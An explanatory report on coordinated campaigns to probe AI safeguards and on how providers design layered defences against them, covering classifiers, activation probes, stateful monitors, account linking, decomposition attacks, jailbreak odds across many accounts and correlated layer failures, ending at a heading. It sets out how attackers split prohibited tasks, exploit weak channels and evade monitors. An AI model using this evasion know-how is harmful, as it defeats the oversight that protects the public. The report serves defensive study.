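# Coordinated probing of AI safeguards across accounts, languages and tools, and how defences are designed against it

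## How AI safeguards are built and what a coordinated probing campaign is

AI safeguards are the measures a company uses to stop an AI model from giving prohibited help, such as instructions for a biological weapon or a working attack on a hospital's network. They include training the model to refuse, scanning conversations with separate programs, limiting who may use which capability, and suspending accounts. A coordinated probing campaign is a set of attempts against those safeguards that share an aim and use or add to one another's results. A campaign can involve one person using a single account over a month, or a group using hundreds of accounts and several languages, with some of the requests inside images or documents.

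Most safeguards judge one conversation at a time, but a campaign may be visible only across many. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the flagship model it released in September 2026, warns that steps that the rules allow individually can add up to a harmful operation when a user spreads them over several sessions, accounts, products or tools.

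### One request through the layers

The large providers use several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar range that includes usage policy, training, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that the major laboratories are converging on this design, which engineers call defence in depth. One reason is that refusal training has not been enough on its own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge that current training techniques are not robust enough. Companies order and name their layers differently, so the route below is a composite.

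Suppose a user asks for help writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in. The first check is on the user's account. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers wider access, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manual vetting of customers whose work requires an exemption from its real-time classifiers. Account status can decide the outcome almost alone. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified defenders. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. An account check covers identity and history but cannot confirm that the person at the keyboard is the one who passed the vetting, so OpenAI counts compromised trusted identities among its threats and Anthropic pays outside firms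 to watch for leaked access keys.

The next layer is an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores text for prohibited content, and its design depends partly on how much computation it requires. OpenAI scans messages in two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether the content touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" then sorts the flagged content by type of threat and blocks the high-risk types. Content that the fast tier passes never reaches the slower one, so this layer can't catch what the fast tier misses. A classifier that reads only the input is also limited because it scores the request before any answer exists. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier input classifiers by scattering fragments of a request through harmless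 material.

The model itself then processes everything in the session, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns, files, images and tool results. Refusal training can therefore use more context from a session than any other layer, but none from other sessions. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. OpenAI measured refusal rates of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for its successor, Astra, on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks with the other production safeguards switched off. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because attacker models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

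While the model works, it produces a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These are its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its simplest form the probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed a, so the extra cost is close to nothing. The difficulty lies in combining the scores of thousands of tokens. Suppose 10 harmful tokens score +5 each, before the squeeze, in a document whose other 9,990 tokens score −1. The average is −0.994, and the document passes. Kramár and colleagues built probes that take the highest-scoring token instead, so that a long harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful passage. Their best probes matched classifiers made from full language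 models at a tiny fraction of the cost, and did better still when a language model took over the roughly 8% of cases in which the probe's score fell between clearly safe and clearly harmful.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends probes as a separate layer because they are tied to the model's own computation, which can make them harder to bypass than text filters. That may be true for known attacks, but Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. When a probe raises an alarm, OpenAI's system pauses the text on its way to the user while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it.

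An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. It can catch harmful content even when the request looked innocent, but some answers make sense only alongside the question. This weakness led Anthropic to use classifiers that read both together.

Offline review starts after the conversation. No user is waiting, so a provider can run slower and stronger models, and Anthropic notes that such monitors can outperform the real-time ones. Offline review happens too late to stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it can reveal a jailbreak in use. Jailbreaks are also found outside the traffic, through a bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks and through contractors who watch forums and black markets. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of a discovery.

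Account enforcement is the last layer. An account that crosses a risk threshold at OpenAI may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, and the company can then add monitoring, restrict capabilities, or suspend the account. This layer relies on patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, but it can miss who is behind an account. A business that builds a product on the API, the interface through which outside software reaches the model, may pass on requests from thousands of people under one account. OpenAI and Anthropic let such customers choose whether to send an identifier for each end user. One person using many accounts is harder to deal with. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, mentions bans on a user's other accounts and steps to stop new ones, which work only if the company can tell that the accounts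 belong together.

### Channels

A channel is a route by which input reaches the system. The layers cover the channels unevenly.

| Channel | Layers that cover it | Where coverage runs thin |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Account checks, enforcement, monitors that link accounts | Content classifiers score text with little or no account history |
| Session | Every real-time layer, within that session | Evidence from earlier sessions reaches only offline review, enforcement and monitors with a memory |
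| Language | Refusal training, classifiers, probes | Performance depends on the languages in each layer's training data |
| Image or audio file | Refusal training and probes, because the model processes the file; text classifiers only through extracted text or a transcript | Meaning that the extraction drops |
| Document | Refusal training, probes, and classifiers that read attachments | Long inputs in which the harmful part is a tiny share |
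| Tool output | Refusal training, and monitors that follow an agent's actions | The text arrives mid-task, after the checks on the account and the first prompt |

In the last two rows, someone other than the user may have written the text. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in material the model reads through a tool or a document. For example, someone might add an instruction to a web page for any visiting AI agent to forward the user's files.

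Session-level safeguards depend on the technical ability to link requests as much as on policy. OpenAI runs a separate monitor on Astra that checks for agents straying from the user's instructions. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says the monitor still checks each of these requests but cannot connect them into one trajectory or pause the conversation automatically.

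### Recall, false positives and the size of a jailbreak

Recall is the share of real attacks that a monitor catches, so one that flags 80 out of 100 attacks has a recall of 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that it blocks or flags. Blocking 5 out of 10,000 harmless conversations, for example, is a rate of 0.05%. Recall and the false-positive rate tend to rise together. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two of OpenAI's safeguarded models on the same kind of biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 1% of the harmless ones, while Astra refused 82.9% and 4.7%.

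Even a very low false-positive rate matters at scale. If a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate screens a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks, it flags 80 attacks and 500 harmless conversations. About six in seven flags are wrong, so a provider that banned every flagged account would mostly ban innocent customers.

The edge of a safeguard is the set of inputs near the line between what it blocks and what it allows. Providers often add a safety margin by blocking some probably harmless requests near that line, so that fewer harmful ones pass. OpenAI, for instance, restricts help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments for users outside its biology access programme, though many who ask will be ordinary researchers.

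A universal jailbreak works for most prohibited requests in a domain, such as one method that gets answers to eight different questions about chemical weapons. A narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a few, and its user has to start again for the next. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects a non-expert building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this type, so the realistic goal is to make them hard to find. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed scale for severity. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the severity of the June 2026 bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model remained contested, although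 the company called the bypass narrow and non-universal.

### Monitors with and without a memory

A single-context monitor scores one conversation or agent session at a time. If a user asks for a copy of a bank's login page on Monday and a program that sends bulk email on Tuesday, the monitor scores each request as ordinary web work. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier sessions and uses it to score a new one, so on Tuesday it can score the two requests together as preparation for fraud.

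The campaigns a system can detect from its memory of past sessions depend on what that memory is tied to. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) ties it to the user ID. Experts list the components of each type of attack, and the system marks which of them a session produced. If an attack has four components, one session might be recorded as 1000 and a later one as 0010. The system merges the two into 1010 and flags the user once the marks cover a set fraction of the list. Harmless sessions add only zeros, so they cannot dilute the record. *Magnet* states that the design assumes the attacker does not spread the work over several accounts.

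In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a system that organises its memory by content instead. It groups each new request with similar ones from all users and adds up the suspicion scores within each group. When a group's total passes a threshold, a language model reads its most suspicious entries together. The system doesn't need proof that two accounts share an owner, but it does need the pieces of an attack to resemble one another.

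According to its published descriptions, OpenAI gives its monitors more context on users it already rates as high risk. On that description, a campaign in which no single account looks risky would not trigger this extra context.

### Three aims of coordination

Some campaigns search for a gap in the safeguard. The attacker tries many inputs, using each refusal or answer to choose the next, until one passes. This kind of campaign leaves the most evidence, because it produces many refused inputs near the edge of what the safeguard blocks, many of them variants of one text. Account enforcement can detect the pattern if it occurs in one account. Detecting it across accounts takes a stateful monitor or an offline analyst, and is easier because attackers tend to reuse text. During two months of red-teaming (attacks by testers who work for the defender), Brown and colleagues found that adaptive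 attackers repeated variants across accounts, so a monitor built for a different problem also caught ordinary jailbreaks. If the attacker sells or posts a working input, threat-intelligence contractors may see it first.

A split-task attack, which research papers call a decomposition attack, leaves far less evidence. The attacker divides a prohibited task into parts that each look harmless, so there may be hardly any refusals to count. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the case of people who sought remote jobs under false identities and had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as an honest applicant might. The remaining evidence is that the requests share a subject and their outputs fit together. But only the attacker puts the outputs together, as Isak and Dressman point out, so the provider has no finished product to inspect.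 A monitor tied to the user ID can detect the pattern within one account, and a monitor that compares content can detect it across several. Each provider sees only the parts sent to it, and misses any work sent to other companies or done on a private machine, where the attacker in the *Benchmarking* paper also has a weaker model running.

The third aim is to harvest outputs at scale, usually to train another model, a practice called illicit distillation when it breaks the provider's terms. Every request may be one that the provider allows, such as a question about mathematics or programming, so refusal training and content classifiers have nothing to act on. The signs are very high volume, steady timing, prompts built from one template, and registration or payment details shared across accounts. These appear in account, billing and traffic records, so the provider's investigators are the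 ones in a position to notice them.

### The evidence and its weak points

Theoretical results are exact but apply only to the assumed attacker. Controlled experiments measure recall directly, but mostly in simulated traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with at most 100 times as many harmless conversations, and their monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless share grew. In red-team exercises, skilled people attack real systems for a limited time and on chosen questions, and Anthropic cautions that its largest exercises tested earlier classifiers than those it deployed. Providers' traffic records and investigations cover real attackers, but only those the provider noticed and chose to describe. The Fable 5 bypass is a single case, and its severity is disputed.

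## The theory of repeated attempts, extra channels and extra layers

An attempt against a safeguard can end with the attacker getting the prohibited help, the provider banning the account, or neither, in which case the attacker can try again. Elementary probability shows how extra accounts, channels and layers change the odds, but the results depend on the assumptions.

### The race between success and a ban

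Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and q the chance that it leads to a ban. Assume that both stay the same throughout and that no attempt affects another. The account succeeds on its first attempt with probability p. It succeeds on its second with probability (1 − p − q)p, because the first must have ended in neither a success nor a ban, and on its third with probability (1 − p − q)²p. Adding up the whole series gives

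p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p / (p + q)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding and q = 0.05 of getting the account banned, the account has about a 2% chance of succeeding before it is banned. On average, it makes about 20 attempts before one or the other happens. Both values are invented for illustration, and the 2% depends only on their ratio.

If an attacker has a hundred accounts that the provider cannot link, each has a separate 0.0196 chance of succeeding before it is banned. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − 0.0196)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%, so at least one succeeds about 86% of the time. Thirty-five accounts give about an even chance. If the first ban removes all hundred accounts, together they have the same chance of success as a single account, about 2%.

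| Defence against 100 accounts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| p = 0.001, q = 0.05, no linking | 86% |
| Twice the chance of a ban (q = 0.1) | 63% |
| A tenth of the chance of success (p = 0.0001) | 18% |
| Each ban removes a group of ten linked accounts | 18% |
| The first ban removes every account at once | 2% |
| The same, but 100 more attempts get through first | 11% |
| The same, but 1,000 more attempts get through first | 64% |

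On these numbers, linking accounts in groups of ten helps as much as making the safeguard ten times harder to beat. The last two rows show that speed also matters, since a provider that links every account correctly but takes a week to act may have lost most of the benefit.

These assumptions are strong. Attackers learn from their failures, so p should rise during a campaign, and treating it as constant understates the danger. The accounts also face the same safeguard, which can help the defender. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a workable jailbreak exists, and that each attempt finds it with probability 0.01 if it does. The average p is still 0.001, but a hundred unlinked accounts now succeed only about 10% of the time, because in the other 90% of cases there is no jailbreak to find. Defenders have little reason to expect this benefit, though, because OpenAI thinks some universal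 jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

The race also assumes that one success is enough. That fits a universal jailbreak, since the attacker can reuse it. With narrow jailbreaks, an attacker gets on average p/q answers, here 0.02, from each account before it is banned. An attacker who needs two dozen answers would therefore go through about 1,200 accounts. This arithmetic supports Anthropic's decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, at least for projects that need many answers.

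Split-task attacks are a harder case because each request looks harmless, so the chance of detecting any one attempt, q, can be close to zero. As q approaches zero, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected, p/(p + q), approaches 1 as long as each attempt has some chance p of success. A persistent attacker then needs only one account.

### The weakest channel

An attacker who can choose among channels will use the one with the best odds, so the provider's exposure is the largest value of pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ) across all channels i. For example, a system might have ten channels, each with q at 0.05. In nine of them p is 0.001, and in the tenth, perhaps a language that the classifier's training data barely covers, it is 0.05. The average p of 0.0059 would give an account about an 11% chance, but an account that uses only the tenth channel has a 50% chance.

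The attacker may not know at first which channel is weak, and will lose some accounts finding out. Coordination reduces these losses, because the surviving accounts can all use what one of them discovered. The weak channel is not always the one where attempts succeed most often. A channel with p = 0.0005 can be weaker than one with p = 0.001 if the provider hardly monitors it. If q is only 0.001 there, an account succeeds before being caught a third of the time. Opening a new channel can raise the best chance an account has on any channel. It can lower that chance only if it also brings in evidence that helps the provider detect attacks elsewhere.

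An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in the area an attacker chooses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check, a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, missed 13.4% of the actions it should have blocked. That figure combines about 6% on two collections of cases with 53% on a third, which covered cloud and identity systems that the rules did not target.

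The type of attack can matter just as much. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around two older open-weight models. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every attack containing an unnatural string of characters but none written in fluent prose. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports a milder version of the same problem. Detectors built on modern language encoders did best in most settings, but a simple word-based model stayed competitive on one of the harder benchmarks, and no detector was best in every setting. A provider that picks its detector by average score may therefore pick the wrong one for the channel an attacker uses.

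### How much a second layer adds

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply if their misses are independent, so two layers that each miss 5% of attacks together miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the common comparison of layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens only if the holes line up. It shows how multiplying the layers' chances of failure, assuming independence, can give a figure as small as one in ten billion.

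Safeguards rarely have such independent holes. For two layers that see the same input, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact joint miss rate:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With both miss rates at 5% and ρ at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, more than ten times the rate for independent layers. When the first layer misses an attack, the second also misses it 53% of the time instead of 5%. The second layer therefore roughly halves the misses, whereas a provider that multiplied the two miss rates would expect it to cut them by a factor of twenty. Even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the joint miss rate. If every joint miss counts as a success and q stays at 0.05, one account wins its race about 5% of the time against the independent layers and 34% against the correlated ones.

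Safety engineers have long treated causes that defeat several barriers together as a separate category. If c is the chance of such a common cause, the joint failure rate is c + (1 − c)m₁m₂, where m₁ and m₂ now cover only independent failures. With m₁ and m₂ at 5% and c at 1%, the total is about 1.2%, and the common cause accounts for four-fifths of it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that an unlikely common cause can dominate when independent failures are rare. A stolen account with vetted access would be a common cause for an AI provider, because the provider has relaxed several layers for that account at once. The same work warns that an independent barrier is of little use if it acts too late, an objection that can be raised against offline review.

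Yang's measurements put the correlated case close to reality. Among 560 actions that deserved blocking, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. Independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the two together missed 5.2%, which works out to a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, against a prediction of 1.4%. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

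n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

where the typical rate is the geometric mean. The 5% layers with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.2 layers. Counting any action that a judge merely referred to a human as a miss, Yang found that two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges only 1.65. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

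A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the overall defence. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed.

Yang used a fixed collection of actions, so the test included no attacker looking for gaps that the layers shared. Alotaibi and Ahmed had attackers adapt to each defence. One classifier, a separate 8-billion-parameter model, cut attack success on their main target from 74% to 3%, so they removed it to see how the other six layers combined. When they attacked each layer separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The 47% already allows for correlation, since it counts requests that defeated every layer, but it still underestimated the success of attacks on the combined layers. The strongest of the six let through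 64.7% alone, against 57.3% for all six together, so adding the other five reduced attack success by about 7 points. Layering also inconvenienced users considerably. The full set of seven refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with the 60% predicted by adding up the refusals of the separate layers.

The reason layers miss the same attacks is less clear. Some harmful requests get through more easily than others, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to this 71% of the association between the six weaker layers on their main target. The share was 34% on the second model. In Yang's data, the corresponding share ranges from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. A second classifier from another company would not remove this part of the correlation. A layer of a different kind, such as Yang's rules, looks like the better choice against attackers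 who do not adapt, but an attacker who knows the rules can write attacks that evade them.

A layer also has to cover the channel an attack uses. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this with assumed detection rates. Refusal training, an input classifier and an output filter together cut the success rate of instructions injected by the user to 6%. For instructions hidden in a retrieved document, the same three layers leave a success rate of 42%, because the input classifier barely covers retrieved text. The rate drops to 4.2% only when a separate model without permissions reads the document and passes on a structured summary. These numbers are illustrative, but the structure is realistic, so layers should be counted separately for each channel. Darapaneni and colleagues also expect layers to fail together if they share a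 model family or handle the same language poorly.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

So far q has been a given number. In practice a provider has to decide which alarms justify a ban, and false alarms become a bigger problem as attacks get rarer. If one session in 100,000 is an attack, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags on average 0.9 attacks and 1,000 harmless sessions in every 100,000, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is a real attack.

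Better recall hardly helps, because even with perfect recall only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% gives one in 12, and the rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half of the alarms to be true. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* therefore argues for testing detectors at strict false-positive limits. A detector may score attacks higher than harmless prompts on average and still miss many attacks when the threshold is set high enough to keep false alarms rare.

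The standard remedy is to run a second check on the flagged sessions, but correlated errors also limit how much this helps. If the second check has the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent, one in 13 of the remaining alarms is true. If the two checks' errors correlate at 0.5, on both attacks and harmless sessions, only one in 590 is true, because the second check tends to misclassify the same sessions as the first.

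Evidence from several sessions can do more. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 here:

odds after a flag = odds before × 90

If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, one flag raises the odds that the flagged account is the attacker's to about 1 to 1,100, a second raises them to 1 to 12, and a third to about 7 to 1. This is the theoretical case for monitors with memory, and experiments have begun to measure their recall. The calculation assumes that the flags are independent and that the monitor flags 90% of an attacker's sessions. Harmless users break the first assumption, because a virologist whose work resembles a prohibited request may trigger the same false alarm every day, and the third alarm gives the provider almost no new information. In split-task attacks, the monitor flags less than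 90% of the attacker's sessions.

Base rates therefore keep q low. If a monitor flags 90% of attempts but the provider bans an account for only one in 18 flags, q is 0.05. Banning on every flag would raise q to 0.9, but it would also ban about 1,100 innocent customers for each attacker.

### What many answers reveal together

A provider can ban an attacker only if it recognises an attempt. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who works out a prohibited answer from several permitted ones. The safeguard may then handle every request correctly and still fail to keep the prohibited answer from the attacker. The paper's test questions covered hazardous biology and chemistry, and a filter flagged this approach less often than a conventional jailbreak method, which suggests a low q.

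They measure the leak by how much more confident the attacker becomes in a harmful but correct answer. If the attacker's belief in that answer rises from b₀ to b₁, the leak is

b₁ × ln(b₁/b₀)

Multiplying by b₁ gives little weight to rises that leave the probability low. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as a leak of 1.98 on this scale and the second as a leak of 0.02.

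A provider might cap the expected leak from any single answer at ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers can then leak at most

kε + a term for the dependence between the answers

Suppose ε is 0.02, roughly the leak when someone choosing among four options goes from 25% to 27% sure of the right one. Fifty such answers may leak up to 1.0 even without the second term, about the same as going from 25% to 83% sure. Answers that repeat one another will leak less. But the upper limit grows with every further question, so capping the leak from each answer doesn't set a fixed cap on the total.

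The dependence term can make things worse. For example, if one answer gives a random number and another gives a door code plus that number, neither answer alone reveals anything about the code, but someone with both can work it out. A filter that scores each answer separately would correctly rate both as harmless.

The provider could instead fix the total leakage and divide it by the number of questions it expects. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple way to enforce the resulting limit on each answer: the system gives its real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. If the worst possible answer leaks 1.0 and the provider wants to keep fifty independent answers within a total of 1.0, it may give a real answer only 2% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions lose 98% of the value. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under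 any safeguard that keeps leakage within the cap, users can learn much only if their subject is far from the harmful one or if the answers steer an attacker towards harmless conclusions.

A provider may be unable to calculate these quantities, because it would need a list of the harmful questions and a good idea of what attackers already believe. The guarantee also covers the worst case, which real answers may never approach, so the 2% is not a forecast. The argument about accumulation still holds, because it does not depend on the exact size of ε. A memory of past sessions would let a provider keep a running total for each user and save the allowance for the questions that need it, but every account that the provider fails to link would start with a fresh allowance.

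### The limits of prompt filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that filters much weaker than the model they protect cannot, in general, be guaranteed to catch requests that are harmful in themselves. The proof uses a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can produce quickly but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

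Their main theorem is that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which is itself hidden in ordinary-looking text. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and act on the instruction. The filter does not, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

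The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals during use. The speed gap is realistic because a provider wants a filter to cost far less than the model. The theorem would not apply to a filter as capable as the model, but then, as Ball and colleagues point out, someone has to make sure that the filter itself is safe, and it is unclear why one would keep the untrusted model.

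Further theorems do not rely on the speed gap. If the model shares a secret key with the malicious user, or has a public key that the user can exploit, then no filter can separate the prompts in a feasible amount of time, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Similarly, for every model there exist another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result matters most for outputs whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan, and much less for a plain recipe for a weapon.

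All of these results show only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, and their proof doesn't show that Claude or GPT models would solve hidden puzzles and obey the contents. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked artificial. The comparison is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely a real attack is.

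Several safeguards fall outside the main theorem. The theorem assumes that a filter can't access the model's internals, but probes can. Refusal training acts inside the model. Account enforcement can use payment records and user history that aren't in the prompt. The theorem applies most directly to a low-compute first classifier that alone determines whether a message is checked further, as in OpenAI's two-tier system. It rules out a proof that such a classifier will work for every possible model, but doesn't show how often a good one fails on the models people actually use.

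### The missing numbers

None of these results gives p, q or the correlations for a real system. Measuring a small p takes many attempts. Three thousand independent attempts without a success show, at the usual 95% confidence, only that p is probably below 0.1% for that attacker's methods. If p were at that limit and q were 5%, a hundred unlinked accounts would still have an 86% chance of at least one success.

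To estimate q, a provider can count the accounts it bans, but it does not know how many attackers it never noticed. It has the same problem estimating the number of accounts in a campaign, because the accounts that matter are the ones it has failed to link. Outside researchers can run simulated campaigns in which they know every account, but they then have to argue that real attackers behave similarly.

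Measuring whether two layers tend to miss the same attacks takes even more data than measuring how often each one misses. If two layers are independent and each misses 1% of attacks, both will miss one attack in 10,000, and a tester would need about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss to rule out a higher rate. Yang had 560 cases. For one pairing of the rules with a judge, the 90% interval for the odds ratio, where 1 means no association, ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang therefore reports that the data showed no link between the two layers' misses and that independence remains unproven.

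## Experiments on tasks split across many accounts

Three studies published between June 2025 and May 2026 tested how well monitors catch split-task attacks in simulated traffic. Some monitors saw one conversation, some saw one user's history, and some saw the requests of every account.

### Misuse uplift

An attacker gains nothing from splitting a question that a freely available model can answer, or that a guarded model answers when asked directly. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (also circulated as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found the existing test sets unsuitable for this reason. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading set on hazardous knowledge. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was too easy because most models, including weak ones, scored above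 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime parts after a simple jailbreak.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models that were willing to answer agreed, and then the 1,227 of those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they kept only the questions that two weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. This left fifty biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and a further set on cybersecurity. The researchers used agreement between models in place of an expert's answer, so a few of the fifty may have the wrong answer marked as correct. The questions still seem to measure real difficulty. Models' scores on them correlated closely with their scores on other hard biology tests (a rank correlation of 0.94), while scores on WMDP's own biology questions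 barely did (0.11).

The study defines misuse uplift as the extra success that the guarded model gives an attacker:

uplift = r(attack) − r(weak)

Here r(attack) is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r(weak) is the share the attacker's weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 25% of the tasks by guessing and the attack completes 50%, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

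Each attack could call the guarded model twelve times per question. The table gives the share of the fifty biology questions answered correctly.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best split-task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly and also resisted the jailbreaks. An ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. Better refusal training may therefore push attackers towards splitting their tasks.

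The gain came from the guarded model's answers, not from the extra rounds of questioning. On WMDP questions that the guarded model would answer directly, splitting lowered accuracy. GPT-5's own training also led it to refuse many of the parts, and it answered only 48.3% of them. Refusals on about half of an account's requests leave a record that defenders could use, even if the requests that get through look innocent.

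### One user's history

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a classifier, seeing one part at a time, could tell parts of the refused questions from parts of WMDP questions that models answer freely. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on a fifth of the prompts from the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. This training made the test easier than real use, because a provider rarely has samples of an attack in advance. But the harmless prompts were questions on hazardous subjects, which are harder to distinguish from attacks than most everyday traffic is.

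The internal activations of Llama 3 8B, a small model, may help explain why split requests are harder to defend against. Jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those of refused questions. Most parts of a split question produced activations close to those of questions that models answer, and the parts looked more harmless as the attacker split the question further.

The next step was to judge the user instead of the request. The simplest monitor reads a user's most recent prompts, up to about a hundred. It worked when half of them were harmful, but failed when an attacker added so many harmless prompts that the harmful ones were no longer among those it read. A better design keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and gives them to a language model to judge together. The researchers tested it on simulated histories of 10 to 400 prompts.

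Memory helped some judges more than others. It raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. Memory is evidently less useful when the model reading it cannot connect the pieces of a split task.

Mixing in harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably. Keeping the highest-scoring prompts stops an attacker from pushing them out of the buffer, but it also makes a harmless user with a long history look more suspicious. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives 5% of harmless prompts a high score. A harmless user with 400 prompts then has about 20 of them in the buffer, much like an attacker who hid 20 harmful prompts among 380 harmless ones. The judge has to tell the two users apart by whether the 20 prompts fit together.

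### One whole conversation

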